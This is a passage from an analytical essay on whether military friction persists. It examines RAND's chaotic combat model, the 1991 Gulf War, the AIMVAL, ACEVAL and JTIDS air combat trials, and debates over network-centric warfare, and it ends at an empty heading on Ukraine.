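R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

A Blue soldier therefore does four times as much damage as a Red one. These equations are linear, so if both armies were twice as large, both would lose twice as many troops. The analysts then added decision rules, which Watts reprints.

| Decision | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Call for reinforcements | Red has at least 4 times Blue's numbers, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red has at most 2.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
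| Withdraw and lose | Red has at least 10 times Blue's numbers, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | Red has at most 1.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

Reinforcements come in blocks of 300, up to five for each side, and arrive 70 steps after the call.

When Blue starts with 830 troops in the model, it beats every Red force from 1,500 to 2,696 and loses to any larger one, as one would expect. When Blue starts with 500, Red wins with as few as 884 troops but loses with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly in between.

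The rules show how a stronger start can leave Red weaker, though Watts does not follow a single battle through. Suppose Blue has 500 troops and Red has 1,240. Red's advantage is 2.48 to one, below its threshold of 2.5, so it calls for reinforcements at once. With 1,260 troops, Red's advantage is 2.52 to one and it does not call. It does not call soon afterwards either, because under these equations Red's advantage grows as long as it has more than twice Blue's numbers. When the first 300 reinforcements arrive, the Red army that began 20 soldiers smaller is about 280 larger. A sharp threshold can therefore turn a small difference in numbers into a large one, although this example does not settle who wins.

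The RAND analysts ruled out rounding errors and the size of the time step as causes of the reversals. They showed that a simplified version of the model, with unlimited reinforcements that depended only on the ratio of forces, met four mathematical conditions typical of chaotic systems. The chaos and reversals came mainly from decisions that responded to the fighting, and they generally disappeared when the analysts had reinforcements arrive on a fixed schedule regardless of what was happening in the battle.

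Scripting reinforcements to arrive at fixed times makes a simulated battle easier to predict, but a commander who followed such a script could not send help where it turned out to be needed. Vinyard objects that scripting removes most of a model's resemblance to reality.

### What the model proves about war

The RAND study was mainly a warning to people who use combat models. A later journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), notes that few modellers claim to predict who will win, but many claim to show which of two weapons or forces is better. Such comparisons assume that extra strength never hurts the side that gets it, but in this model it sometimes does.

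The result is much more limited as evidence about real battles. Dewar and colleagues wrote that the chaos in their equations and the chaos of war might be related, but that it was "too easy to presume that they are necessarily connected". They called for serious thought and research before connecting the two.

Watts offered his own work as that research. He also argued that feedback can make the outcome of combat structurally unpredictable by magnifying the smallest differences, including those that come from human decisions. He concluded that new technology might reduce friction for a time but could not substantially reduce its potential magnitude.

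Watts is right that unpredictability does not require lawless events or gross mistakes. The model is completely deterministic, and its results still defy common sense. This is a good reply to the view that complete prediction only needs more data, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion about technology. Physicists have found chaos in fluids and electrical circuits, which makes chaos in war plausible but doesn't show how often a tiny difference decides a battle. Even the model was orderly when Blue started with 830 troops.

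The value of better measurement also depends on how far ahead a commander must predict. In the logistic map, a thousandfold improvement in measurement made about ten more steps predictable, though the distant future remained unpredictable. That may be enough for a commander who has to predict only the next five. Watts shows at most that sensors cannot remove uncertainty over an unlimited time. They might still remove much of it for the next hour, which is as far ahead as a commander needs to see in some battles.

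Vinyard's later tests suggest that the disorder is both more common and more manageable. He varied the model's settings around their original values and produced 144 maps, each covering tens of thousands of battles. Reversals appeared somewhere on 78 of them. A map counted even if most of it was orderly, so this does not mean that more than half of the battles were chaotic.

He then let the settings vary slightly at random, as they would in a real fight. Varying the rates at which troops inflicted losses reduced his measure of disorder by a factor of about 10,000 on average. Red's chance of winning then rose much more steadily with its numbers, although the winner of a close battle was still unpredictable. Other choices of what to randomise increased the disorder about a hundredfold. This agrees with Thomas Lucas's warning in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (1997)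 that where randomness is added, and how much, can change a model's results substantially.

Poincaré observed that people who are brought together no longer decide independently but influence one another like sheep, which is a reason not to rely too much on averages where people are concerned. Clausewitz's frightened soldiers, whose reports err in the same direction, are an example.

### Is chaos only a metaphor?

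Sceptics object that chaos theory gives strategists only a metaphor. A physicist who calls a fluid chaotic can name the variables, measure them and estimate how fast two nearly identical states diverge, but nobody has done this for a war. On this view, calling a campaign chaotic is just a more scientific-sounding way of calling it unpredictable.

The objection is hard to answer from history because a battle can't be rerun with one small change, the way an experimenter can release a pendulum twice from almost the same place. A historian may argue that Jena would have ended differently if one messenger had arrived ten minutes earlier, but he has no second battle to compare it with. The RAND analysts could make that comparison as often as they liked, but only in a simulated battle.

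Supporters of the idea concede part of this. Beyerchen calls the magnets a metaphor, and he wrote another paper on nonlinearity and "the Importance of Imagery". Tom Czerwinski's defence primer *Coping with the Bounds* (1998) reprints Beyerchen's 1992 article as "The Keystone" and puts metaphors first among its aids to learning. Beyerchen defends the metaphor by arguing that theories of war already rely on a mental picture, in which large effects need large causes and the parts of a problem can be solved one at a time. He thinks officers with an engineering education are particularly likely to hold this picture. Replacing a misleading picture with a better one can improve judgement even if nobody can calculate anything from the new one.

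This is a reasonable defence of the idea as a teaching aid, but it cannot support a claim about how much friction future technology will leave, because the mathematics so far describes only models of combat. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) reports that another model besides RAND's, in which the defender withdraws under a set rule, can settle down, oscillate or become chaotic.

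Planners can use the models without deciding whether war is chaotic. Beyerchen quotes two specialists in nonlinear dynamics who criticise analysts for running a simulation once, seeing it settle and announcing the solution. The specialists recommend trying many starting conditions. A staff can test its plan this way by making a column an hour late or the enemy a tenth stronger. The result may barely change. If it reverses, the staff should not trust its estimate at that point, and spare time or troops would help more there than a more precise timetable.

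## What do the 1991 Gulf War and air combat tests show?

We need evidence from wars and trials, not just combat models of how friction might arise, to tell whether it has lasted. Watts took his main case from the 1991 Gulf War, the most recent large war when he wrote, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 43 days. The coalition had satellite reconnaissance, laser-guided bombs and the F-117, a bomber that was hard to detect on radar, so its operations were a good place to look for signs that technology had begun to remove friction.

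From 1991 to 1993, Watts headed the study of operations and effectiveness in the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a review that the Secretary of the Air Force commissioned. Much of his evidence comes from the survey's volumes. He had also flown fighters over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968, and said he had faced nearly all of the coalition aircrews' problems himself. He therefore knew the material better than most critics could, but he was also judging evidence he had helped to select, and he already had a view of what war is like.

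### Cloud over Baghdad

The coalition's air planners had about five months to script the first two days of bombing. The third day was the first they had to plan during the war, and it became known as the day "from hell". Some F-111F bombers turned back that day because they could not find their refueling tankers.

Weather did more damage to the plan. Low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the F-117 strikes planned for the second and third nights to be aborted or to fail. On 25 February, the second day of the ground offensive, weather stopped every F-117 flight. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, the coalition's chief air planner, called weather his "number-one problem". Haywood Hansell, an American general who helped plan the bombing of Germany in the Second World War, had also considered weather a greater obstacle than the German air force.

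Watts also counts a loss of accuracy as friction. After three days, commanders told pilots to bomb from medium altitude, where Iraqi guns and small missiles could do less harm, and this restriction lasted until the ground offensive began. The F-16s and F/A-18s mostly carried unguided bombs. An F-16 pilot who released them at around 15,000 feet could miss by 120 feet even if he did everything right, and Watts suspects that misses of 200 feet or more were common.

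This is a weaker example of friction than the cloud. The commanders deliberately gave up accuracy to protect aircraft and crews, and the trade worked as they intended. It involves friction only because their original plan had assumed that pilots could bomb from low altitude.

### Nuclear sites missing from the target list

The coalition also wanted to destroy Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 1981 Israeli aircraft had bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Iraq responded by switching to enriched uranium, which it tried to make by three methods at once. It scattered the work across many sites, misled international inspectors and built decoys.

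In the last days of the war, American intelligence listed eight nuclear targets and believed that bombing had destroyed five and damaged two. Inspectors later found 39 nuclear facilities at 19 places, so at least 11 of those places were not on the list. They also concluded that Iraq had probably been 18 to 24 months from its first crude nuclear device. Coalition intelligence had thought it was some years away, perhaps a decade or more.

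More accurate bombs would not have helped against buildings that nobody knew about. The damage reports were also misleading because they covered only the target list, so seven out of eight looked like success. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, apparently still believed some time after the war that the bombing had destroyed the programme. Clausewitz's officer was similarly misled by reports that agreed with one another. Inspectors later removed much of the threat that the bombers had missed.

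### How the Republican Guard escaped

Schwarzkopf's other main target was the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped troops. He planned for US Marines to hold the Iraqis in place by attacking towards Kuwait City, while two army corps swung round from the west and destroyed the Guard. The army expected this "left hook" to take seven to ten days. But the Marines had learned how weak the Iraqis were from fighting around the Saudi town of Khafji in late January, and they changed their own plan so that they would reach Kuwait City in three days.

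The ground offensive began at about four in the morning on 24 February. The heavy units in the west were due to wait another 24 hours, but by 8.40 Schwarzkopf had reports of demolitions in Kuwait City, which suggested that the Iraqis were preparing to leave. He had the heavy units attack that afternoon instead. As darkness approached, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks, who commanded VII Corps, consulted his three division commanders and decided to stop until morning, which Schwarzkopf had not intended. Richard Swain, the historian of the army headquarters above Franks, writes that a gap was opening between the battle Franks was fighting and the one Schwarzkopf was picturing from a basement in Riyadh.

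On the night of 25 February the Iraqis began a general withdrawal. The coalition's ground commanders had expected them to stand and fight, and no longer knew where many Iraqi units were. The weather was among the worst of the war, and on 27 February ground and air forces coordinated so badly that many Iraqi tanks got away. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his own leading troops were. VII Corps effectively halted at 1.30 am on 28 February, six and a half hours before the official end of the offensive. Swain attributes the halt to the fatigue of key commanders, who had hardly slept for four days.

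On 1 March 1991 the surviving Iraqi forces had about 840 tanks, including at least 365 Republican Guard T-72s. Two Guard divisions were among the troops that gathered on Kuwait's border in October 1994, and the United States rushed about 14,000 personnel back to the Gulf.

Watts attributes the escape to more than Franks's halt. VII Corps started late and could not make up the lost hours, the enemy used those hours to leave, and the commanders were most tired when speed mattered most. This fits better than any of the air examples with Clausewitz's claim that difficulties accumulate.

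### The losing side

Iraq suffered far worse friction than the coalition. In air-to-air combat Iraq lost 33 aircraft, while the coalition is believed to have lost one. Coalition fighters and bombers flew over 68,000 armed sorties, and Iraq flew fewer than 1,000. Only two Iraqi aircraft are known to have set out to attack ground targets, and a Saudi F-15 shot down both before they could release their weapons.

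The Iraqi air force hoped to wait out the bombing in hardened shelters. On the night of 22 January, coalition aircraft began destroying the shelters one at a time with laser-guided bombs, and within three days Iraqi aircraft were fleeing to Iran. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, relied on his army to kill so many coalition soldiers that their governments would give up, and he assumed that it could move safely at night. On 30 January, a coalition aircraft carrying JSTARS, a radar that tracks vehicles over a large area, detected at least two Iraqi brigades driving south in the dark. Air strikes stopped them before they reached the Saudi border.

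The contrast supports Watts's view that the frictional differential, or the difference in friction between the two opponents, matters most in combat. He thinks the coalition won so easily because the Iraqis suffered far more friction, even though coalition forces had plenty themselves.

But not every Iraqi disadvantage was friction. Watts admits that Iraq had not designed its air force to fight so large and capable an opponent, and that the air force did not seriously contest the sky. A small air force that stays on the ground because it expects to lose is doing what its commanders intend. Iraq's discovery that its shelters gave no protection is a much better example of friction, because it upset a plan. If every disadvantage of the weaker side counts as friction, then it is true by definition that the side with more friction loses.

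### Pilots who did not see the attack coming

Watts turned to air combat for numbers, because a few aircraft are easier to follow than thousands of soldiers. Several successful fighter pilots of the Second World War thought most of their victims never saw them. The German pilot Erich Hartmann, who claimed more kills than anyone else in that war, put the share at 80%, and the American Mark Hubbard put it at 90%. These figures are the pilots' own impressions, but later records are more systematic.

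US Air Force analysts reconstructed 112 air engagements in which at least one aircraft was lost over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973. North Vietnam lost 75 fighters and the US lost 37 aircraft. In 67 engagements the crew under attack was apparently unaware of it, and in another 24 the crew noticed too late to defend itself properly. Together these make up 81% of the engagements. Israeli F-16 pilots reported that in 1982, excluding gun kills, 60% of their victims did not react before the weapon hit.

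Watts interprets the 81% as a failure of situation awareness. A pilot has situation awareness if he knows where everyone in the fight is, what they are doing and where they will be next. Situation awareness isn't quite the opposite of friction, because a pilot who sees a missile one second before it hits understands his situation but can no longer do anything about it.

The 81% describes only crews who lost their aircraft. The same project documented 394 engagements from November 1968 to January 1973, and most ended without a loss. Pilots may often have failed to notice an enemy and survived, so the figure does not measure how dangerous it was to be unaware. It does show what a typical defeat was like, and the similarity between Southeast Asia and the Israeli reports is among Watts's best evidence that new aircraft and missiles had done little to change that.

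### Testing pilots against hardware

In the late 1970s the US military ran two large flight tests, AIMVAL and ACEVAL, over an instrumented range in Nevada. "Blue" crews flew the new F-15s and F-14s, and "Red" crews flew F-5Es, small fighters that stood in for the Soviet MiG-21. Both sides had guns and heat-seeking missiles for close range, but only Blue had a radar-guided missile. A third test, of the new AMRAAM radar-guided missile, began in flight simulators in 1981.

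| Trial | Planned size | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| AIMVAL | 540 valid engagements, 1,800 sorties | Five heat-seeking missile designs, with up to two aircraft against four |
| ACEVAL | 360 valid engagements, 1,488 sorties | Numbers, force ratios and help from controllers on the ground, with up to four against four |
| AMRAAM | Over 1,200 engagements, about 10,000 simulator sorties | A longer-range missile in fighter sweeps and attacks on escorted bombers |

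Lieutenant Colonel "Shad" Dvorchak, who helped analyse the test data, found that in ACEVAL the interactions between the people involved influenced results five times as much as factors such as force ratio. The designers of ACEVAL had expected the outcome of long-range fights to depend mainly on electronics and weapons, so that a good test would let them predict who would win. Dvorchak also found that in AIMVAL small advantages in equipment tended to disappear as opponents adapted to them.

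The best-known fight of the two tests was a practice engagement that pilots called the "Towering Inferno". Four Blue aircraft met four Red ones, and all eight were out of the fight in 1 minute and 52 seconds. At the start, Blue assigned no one to two of the Red aircraft, and those two quickly shot down two of the Blue. Analysts later reviewed about 140 of ACEVAL's four-against-four engagements, including practice flights, and did not find one in which "sorting", the pilots' term for dividing up the targets, had gone perfectly.

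Both tests had a flaw that favoured Dvorchak's view. The rules required pilots to identify an enemy by eye before firing, so Blue could not make full use of its longer-range missile. The AMRAAM trial dropped this requirement in about half of its standard engagements and used ordinary squadron crews instead of the earlier tests' small, specially chosen group. Situation awareness still came out as "the single most important factor affecting engagement outcomes". Better equipment improved Blue's overall ratio of kills to losses, but small differences, above all in awareness, most often decided single fights.

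Watts thought this settled the argument "in favor of Clausewitz". He was not a neutral judge, since he had already interpreted AIMVAL the same way in a 1977 article arguing against a fighter ace who thought hardware would decide future battles. He also gives only the rank of the effect in the AMRAAM trial, not its size. Because the trial was run in simulators, it left out danger, the first source of friction on Clausewitz's list. It therefore provides good evidence about attention and information under time pressure, but little about fear.

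### Fighters with a data link

If awareness decides air combat, equipment that improves it should give an advantage, and Watts reports a trial that found this. The Joint Tactical Information Distribution System (JTIDS) is a data link that shows each pilot the known positions of friends and enemies and the targets that others in his flight have chosen, so it helps directly with sorting.

Between September 1993 and September 1994, a project with 20 F-15Cs tested the JTIDS link in mock fights that ranged from four against four to eight against eighteen. A radar aircraft supported the linked fighters on 70% of the scheduled missions. Their opponents lacked the link but had much the same combination of fighters and radar aircraft that the coalition used in the Gulf War, when F-15Cs shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without a loss. The linked fighters shot down at least four opponents for each aircraft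 they lost.

Watts took this result mainly from a briefing by the squadron that flew the trial, but other evidence also points to a large effect. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, which Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon, covers more than 12,000 sorties from the same project. It finds that effectiveness was almost three times as high with the link as with voice radio alone. This need not conflict with the four to one, which is the ratio of a side's kills to its losses, not a comparison of results with and without the link.

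British crews had similar results. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the best Royal Air Force pilots had never done better than a draw against F-15Cs. With the link, they beat F-15Cs that had only voice radio by about four to one. They had also adopted new tactics, so the link may not explain all of the improvement. Watts thinks better tactics, training or organisation might produce gains as large as the link's, but says this would need testing.

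He does not accept JTIDS as evidence that technology is removing friction. The link lowered friction for one side and left the other side's unchanged, so in his terms it shifted the differential between them. If the enemy acquired a similar link, the advantage would return to the crews who could absorb the information and act on it faster. He also expects new equipment to cause new kinds of problems, because nobody can foresee all of its effects.

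This is a plausible account of who would win, but it does not show that friction would return to its old level. If both sides had the link and it halved the number of times each was taken by surprise, the differential would be zero again, but both sides would face less friction than before. A trial with the link on both sides could test this, but Watts does not report one.

His account of the Gulf War shows that a general who wants more than victory has to care about how much friction his own side suffers, even if the enemy suffers more. Iraq suffered far more friction than the coalition, and the coalition won. But the coalition's own friction still caused it to miss the nuclear programme and let much of the Republican Guard escape.

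### Was friction as great in 1991 as in 1940?

Watts claims that the gap in friction between the two sides in 1991 was not appreciably different from the gap in May 1940, when Germany defeated France and the Low Countries. According to the preface to Watts's first edition, Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, asked in late 1995 whether friction had been declining. In May 1996, Beyerchen raised the problem of how to measure it. Watts then added two rough measures, which he did not have when he first made the comparison.

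The first measure is decision-cycle time, the time a side takes to respond to events with a new decision. In 1940 the Germans sent most of their tanks through the Ardennes, a wooded region that the Allies thought impassable. Only hours before German tanks crossed the Meuse near Sedan, French commanders still expected the main attack further north. Watts estimates that by 15 May the contest was like a chess game in which the Germans made two moves for each Allied move.

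In 1991 the Iraqis failed to notice two coalition corps moving hundreds of miles west during 39 days of bombing. Once the ground attack began, it was like a chess game in which the coalition had two or more moves for each Iraqi one, and the Iraqis could see coalition pieces only when attacked by them. On this measure, the imbalance was, if anything, slightly larger than in 1940.

The second measure is the set of workable options each side has left. In both campaigns the loser's options shrank within days until the best one was to save as many troops and as much equipment as possible. But for the first three weeks of the Gulf War, Iraq could still have negotiated a withdrawal from Kuwait without giving up its sovereignty, a choice that France and its neighbours did not have. Watts therefore thinks the gap in options between the two sides may have been smaller in 1991 than in 1940.

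The two measures support slightly different conclusions, and Watts's method includes no rule for weighting them. He admits that no overall measure of friction exists. Beyerchen suggested that the imbalance may be better pictured as a changing shape with many dimensions than as a single number. Neither measure captures a mismatch between a side's aims and the means it uses, which Watts also counts as friction.

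Watts's choice of campaigns is also a problem. He picked these two partly because they were alike in length and scale, and both were lopsided victories in which the winner missed something important (in 1940, about 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk). Campaigns with such similar results were likely to show a similar imbalance in friction, so they cannot show a trend over the half-century between them. They are even weaker evidence about the amount of friction on each side, which could have fallen for both without changing the difference.

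### What could count against permanence?

Watts calls his claims about friction "empirically refutable", but one of them is only that friction will keep the potential to decide between success and failure. No war could refute that, because friction could have that potential without affecting the war's outcome. He also predicts that if technology reduces friction in one area, friction will "simply balloon in others". Without a measure of total friction, a critic who showed a large fall in one area still could not tell whether the total had changed.

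Test results could count against parts of Watts's case. If the designers of ACEVAL had been right, equipment and numbers of aircraft would have predicted the results, which Watts acknowledges would have been a sharp break with past combat. A stronger version of the test would give both sides a good data link and ask analysts to predict the winners from hardware and numbers of aircraft alone. If the analysts were usually right, even in close fights, his view that human limits are a basic source of friction would be in doubt.

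Comparing the same measure across successive wars could provide other evidence. For example, the share of downed crews who did not see the attack might fall from around 60% to 10%, with no new cause of loss taking the place of surprise. Watts notes that satellite-guided bombs may reduce the number of strikes lost to cloud, unless the enemy interferes with the signal. A lasting fall of this kind, between well-equipped opponents, would count against his view that friction persists "relatively undiminished". It would not refute the weaker view that some friction will always remain. His evidence supports that view well, but few planners would dispute it.

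Such counts would also have to include successes. Watts found friction at every level of the Gulf War, but anyone who looks for failures in a war with tens of thousands of sorties will find some. The F-117 strikes are more informative than the missing tankers because he compares the number of failures with the number of strikes planned. He gives no such total for most of his examples.

### Friction or a bad plan?

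Some plans would fail even if nothing went wrong, so a failed plan is not always evidence of friction. One rough test, which is the present author's own, is to ask whether the plan would have worked if all the planners' assumptions had been true. If it would have, friction is a reasonable explanation; otherwise, the plan was bad. The test also requires asking whether the planners could have known that their assumptions were false.

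The F-117 strikes pass the first part of the test, since most of them would probably have succeeded in clear weather. The bombing of the nuclear programme also passes, since it might have worked if the target list had been complete. The coalition had some excuse for the gaps in the list, because Iraq had spent years hiding the sites.

The ground offensive is harder to classify. If the Marines took Kuwait City in three days and the left hook needed seven to ten, the Iraqis would have time to leave even with every unit on schedule. That was a fault in the plan, and both timetables were available before the attack. But the fault may have survived because nobody fitted the Marines' new schedule to the army's old one. Such a failure between headquarters is friction in the narrow sense, which can therefore spoil a plan while people are still writing it.

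The argument over army doctrine is harder to settle. James Burton argued in 1993 that the army should have encircled the Republican Guard before attacking it. Instead, army units advanced side by side and struck head-on. Army officers who had fought in the war angrily rejected his criticism. Watts agrees with Burton and treats the army's wish to keep its units in line as an example of friction in the narrow sense.

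The commanders tried to reduce friction by keeping their units in line so that they would not get in one another's way. If Burton is right, they gave up too much to keep that order, and their plan was a bad one. Calling that choice friction as well makes the term too broad, because it would then cover both the confusion inside an army and the precautions against it.

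## Can better sensors, networks and AI clear the fog?

In the JTIDS trial, a shared picture gave pilots a large advantage, but the trial covered only fights among a few aircraft in open sky. In the 1990s several senior American officers expected similar gains across all of warfare. The best known was Admiral William Owens, who until 1996 was Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the US armed forces. He made his case to general readers in *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000).

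### Joining sensors to weapons

Owens (1996), in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, complained that the Pentagon planned and paid for new equipment item by item, and so missed what the items could do together. He sorted the equipment into three groups: sensors that find the enemy and track one's own units, command systems that turn the sensors' data into a picture of the battle and then into orders, and precision weapons that carry out the orders. A radar aircraft that spots a column of tanks is little use if its report takes six hours to reach anyone who can attack them. When all three groups work as one system, the sensors also show what each strike achieved, so the next decision starts from better information. Owens expected US forces to complete this cycle of sensing, deciding and striking before an opponent had responded to the previous strike.

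Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser at the Pentagon, made a similar case in January 1998 under the name "network-centric warfare". According to a summary in a hostile reply by the US Marine colonel T. X. Hammes, they proposed three linked grids, for sensing, command and attack (Hammes, in *War Isn't A Rational Business*). Their model was the company whose information network lets it dominate a market so completely that it locks its rivals out. They argued that an enemy facing a fully networked force would have to submit.

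They also cited Metcalfe's law, which holds that the power of a network grows with the square of its membership. The law is based on the number of pairs of members who can exchange information. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190 when a network grows from 10 members to 20. But the count doesn't show that the members have anything useful to exchange, and frightened soldiers can pass exaggerated reports along the same links.

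According to a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress, summarised by AFCEA, units that shared information over a network would improve its quality and gain a common understanding of the situation. They could then coordinate directly with one another, which advocates called self-synchronisation, and the whole force would become faster and more effective. If this works, it reduces two of Clausewitz's sources of friction, bad information and resistance inside one's own forces, but it does much less about danger and exhaustion.

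The advocates could cite the JTIDS trial and the one-sided victory of 1991. In the foreword to the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski later claimed that progress was "evident in Afghanistan, Iraq, and elsewhere". He headed that office, and the booklet promoted its programme, so his claim is much weaker evidence than the trial.

### Thinning the fog, shifting it or abolishing it

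Better equipment might thin the fog at a given place and time, shift it to the enemy, or remove it entirely. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Owens made the first two claims and denied the third. He wrote that his system "does not offer omniscience or omnipotence" and that fog and friction matter in relative terms, by how much each side suffers compared with the other. This idea is close to Watts's frictional differential, although Watts expected much less from technology.

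Elsewhere in the same article, Owens was less careful and counted an opponent's operational plans among the things US forces would know. A satellite can photograph tanks, but a plan may exist only in a few people's heads and can change overnight. The Publishers Weekly review of *Lifting the Fog of War* described him as optimistic about eliminating "fog and friction".

Some official definitions went further. H. R. McMaster's *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) quotes one in which "dominant battlespace knowledge" includes the ability to predict the enemy's next actions and the outcome of combat "with a very high degree of confidence", an ability that would nearly eliminate the fog in practice.

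### What a perfect map would leave out

McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel at the US Army War College, dated his paper 7 April 2003, when American troops were already fighting in Baghdad. He argued that the Pentagon was designing its future forces around an assumption nobody had tested. Its draft concept for future operations described enemies as adaptive and hard to predict, but still relied on the assumption that US forces would know what those enemies were doing. The officers who worked on the draft were sceptical and removed its boldest claims, including one that intelligence would let commanders "anticipate the unexpected", but they could not remove the assumption. In other documents, "perfect" intelligence was changed to "near-perfect" without any change to the plans.

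McMaster took four lasting sources of uncertainty from Clausewitz: the politics of a war, the people who fight it, its complexity, and the interaction between the opponents. In his example, sensors have located every enemy position, but the commander still has to guess whether the first shock will stiffen the enemy's resistance or shatter it, and whether other powers will be frightened or indignant. The enemy's next move also depends partly on what the commander does, so there is nothing yet for a sensor to detect.

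This is a strong argument that the fog cannot be abolished, but much can still be predicted. For example, an armoured division without fuel will not attack tomorrow, whatever its commander intends. McMaster accepts that technology can greatly reduce friction, but he objects to building an army that works only if friction is almost eliminated.

This matters because, under the draft concept, near-certainty would let commanders use "tailored" forces, and a force matched to the enemy it can see has little left to fight one it has missed. Hammes likewise argues that a force designed for uncertainty still does well if its knowledge turns out to be nearly perfect, while a force designed for perfect knowledge loses without it. He doesn't mention that spare battalions and heavy armour take ships, fuel and weeks to move, so a commander who insists on bringing them may arrive too late.

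### A bridge over the Euphrates

The 2003 invasion of Iraq gave both camps evidence. McMaster credited new equipment, especially systems that showed commanders where friendly forces were, with making US units much more agile. Many commanders could follow their units on a screen, which Schwarzkopf could not do in 1991, so they clearly had less uncertainty about their own forces.

They had a much poorer view of the enemy. On 2 April 2003 a US armoured battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone seized Objective Peach, a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad. Iraqi troops with tanks attacked it that night. Marcone later told the journalist David Talbot, for *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), that he had received warning of only a much smaller force. Conventional armoured troops like these were the kind of enemy that American sensors could find most easily.

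Marcone's battalion held the bridge. It had its own tanks and could survive being surprised, whereas a lighter force relying on early warning might not have. One battle can't show how often the network failed, but this one supports McMaster's view that an army should keep enough extra strength to handle threats its sensors miss.

Hammes's examples concern enemies who were harder to see. In Mogadishu in 1993, American forces could not use their sensors to see inside buildings or tell fighters from civilians in the street, and US commanders did not know that the Somalis had brought large numbers of rocket-propelled grenades back into the city. Owens had conceded that a city like Mogadishu would be harder to observe than a desert, but he did not think this was a reason to stop trying. Hammes concluded that an enemy who defeats one grid disables the whole system. This goes too far, because Owens's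 design included spare links and sensors, and a force that loses some of its information can keep fighting with the rest.

Later events strengthened Hammes's other example. In February 1998, he complained that after more than seven years of watching Iraq, the United States still did not know where Saddam Hussein kept his weapons of mass destruction. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Hammes had questioned only where the weapons were, when he should also have questioned whether they existed. More sensors might not have helped, because an analyst who is sure that weapons exist can take an empty site as evidence that they are well hidden.

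### Friendly helicopters in a watched sky

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the airspace. No enemy took part, so the accident shows what can go wrong within a force even when it has excellent sensors.

The army officer Scott Snook reconstructed it in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Schrage, who reviewed Snook's book alongside Owens's in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, writes that Snook looked for a culprit but "no smoking gun emerged". The device that should have identified the helicopters as friendly apparently did not work. An experienced F-15 pilot misidentified the type of helicopter. The AWACS crew seldom trained as a team, and its leaders often skipped simulator sessions. The air force seldom included the army's helicopter flights in its mission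 plans.

Snook attributed the combination to what he called practical drift, in which each unit gradually adapts the written rules to its own daily work. This does no harm while the units rarely meet, but when they do meet, each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. This is friction in the narrow sense, and a better radar would not have prevented it. A data link such as JTIDS can reliably identify a friend only if the friend is on the network. Pilots who expect the screen to show every friend may even be quicker to take an unidentified aircraft for an enemy.

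Schrage cites this case to argue against Owens and adds one from the 1991 Gulf War, when nearly everyone who needed a radio had one. In one of the first battles, so many people tried to talk at once that they clogged the channels, and it took hours to settle who could speak and when. All the pairs of users that Metcalfe counts could connect, but for a while this made communication worse.

He also compares generals to financial traders, who have nearly perfect data and still find someone to take the other side of every trade. The comparison is only partly fair, because a buyer and a seller can both be right if their needs differ. His better evidence comes from Owens's own account of the Gulf and Kosovo wars, in which many of the most serious disputes among commanders were over how to interpret excellent data.

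### Knowing more or needing less

The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld offered a way to think about such failures in *Command in War* (1985), where he called the history of command "an endless quest for certainty". McMaster opens his paper with that line. Van Creveld argued that certainty depends on both how much information a commander has and how much his task requires. A general may need only a few facts to be certain enough for a simple task, but may have thousands and still lack the one that a complicated task depends on.

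An organisation that knows too little for its task therefore has two remedies. It can collect and process more information, which usually means more channels and a larger headquarters. Or it can arrange itself and its task so that it needs less information, for example by drilling its troops to do a few simple things or by dividing the task into parts that smaller units can handle largely by themselves. Van Creveld found that armies which gave their subordinates this freedom had generally done better than those which tried to direct everything from the centre. In the example of the eight converging columns, the staff must follow every column closely if the plan needs all eight, but can lose track of two if the plan can work with six.

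Self-synchronisation was partly an attempt to combine both remedies by giving small units more freedom and more information. But commanders with better information may also set harder tasks. To destroy one building with a guided bomb, an air force has to know which building matters and exactly where it is. Owens's sensors would supply more information, but his precision weapons would also need more, so commanders could know far more than their predecessors and be no more certain of success.

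Information systems also create friction of their own because they need a great deal of work. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US naval officer, studied how military units use these systems for his book *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). He found staff reconciling incompatible databases, correcting labels, and writing their own software when the official product did not fit the job. As armies rely more on computers to see the battlefield, more of their uncertainty is about the state of the computer systems.

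Lindsay concluded that such systems can work well. In 1940 the Royal Air Force used radar, observers and standard plotting tables to direct its fighters against German bombers, which worked because the problem was fairly stable and the organisation suited it. He contrasted this with a special operations force in western Iraq, where he had served. Its routines were good for finding people to raid, but poorly suited to a conflict that depended heavily on local politics. Its screens could therefore show steady progress while it worked on the wrong problem. If Lindsay is right, a new sensor helps an organisation most when the enemy's behaviour fits the categories the organisation has prepared.

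Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that sensors, networks, autonomy and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and may create new ones. Carlson and Gurantz (2022), in *Clausewitz in Space*, name four sources of friction in military space operations: reliance on complex technology, the space environment, limits on manoeuvring spacecraft, and the difficulty of intelligence. Armies get much of their view of the ground from satellites, so these problems can also affect headquarters on the ground. Carlson and Gurantz think training and technology can address them.

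### The transparent battlefield in Ukraine

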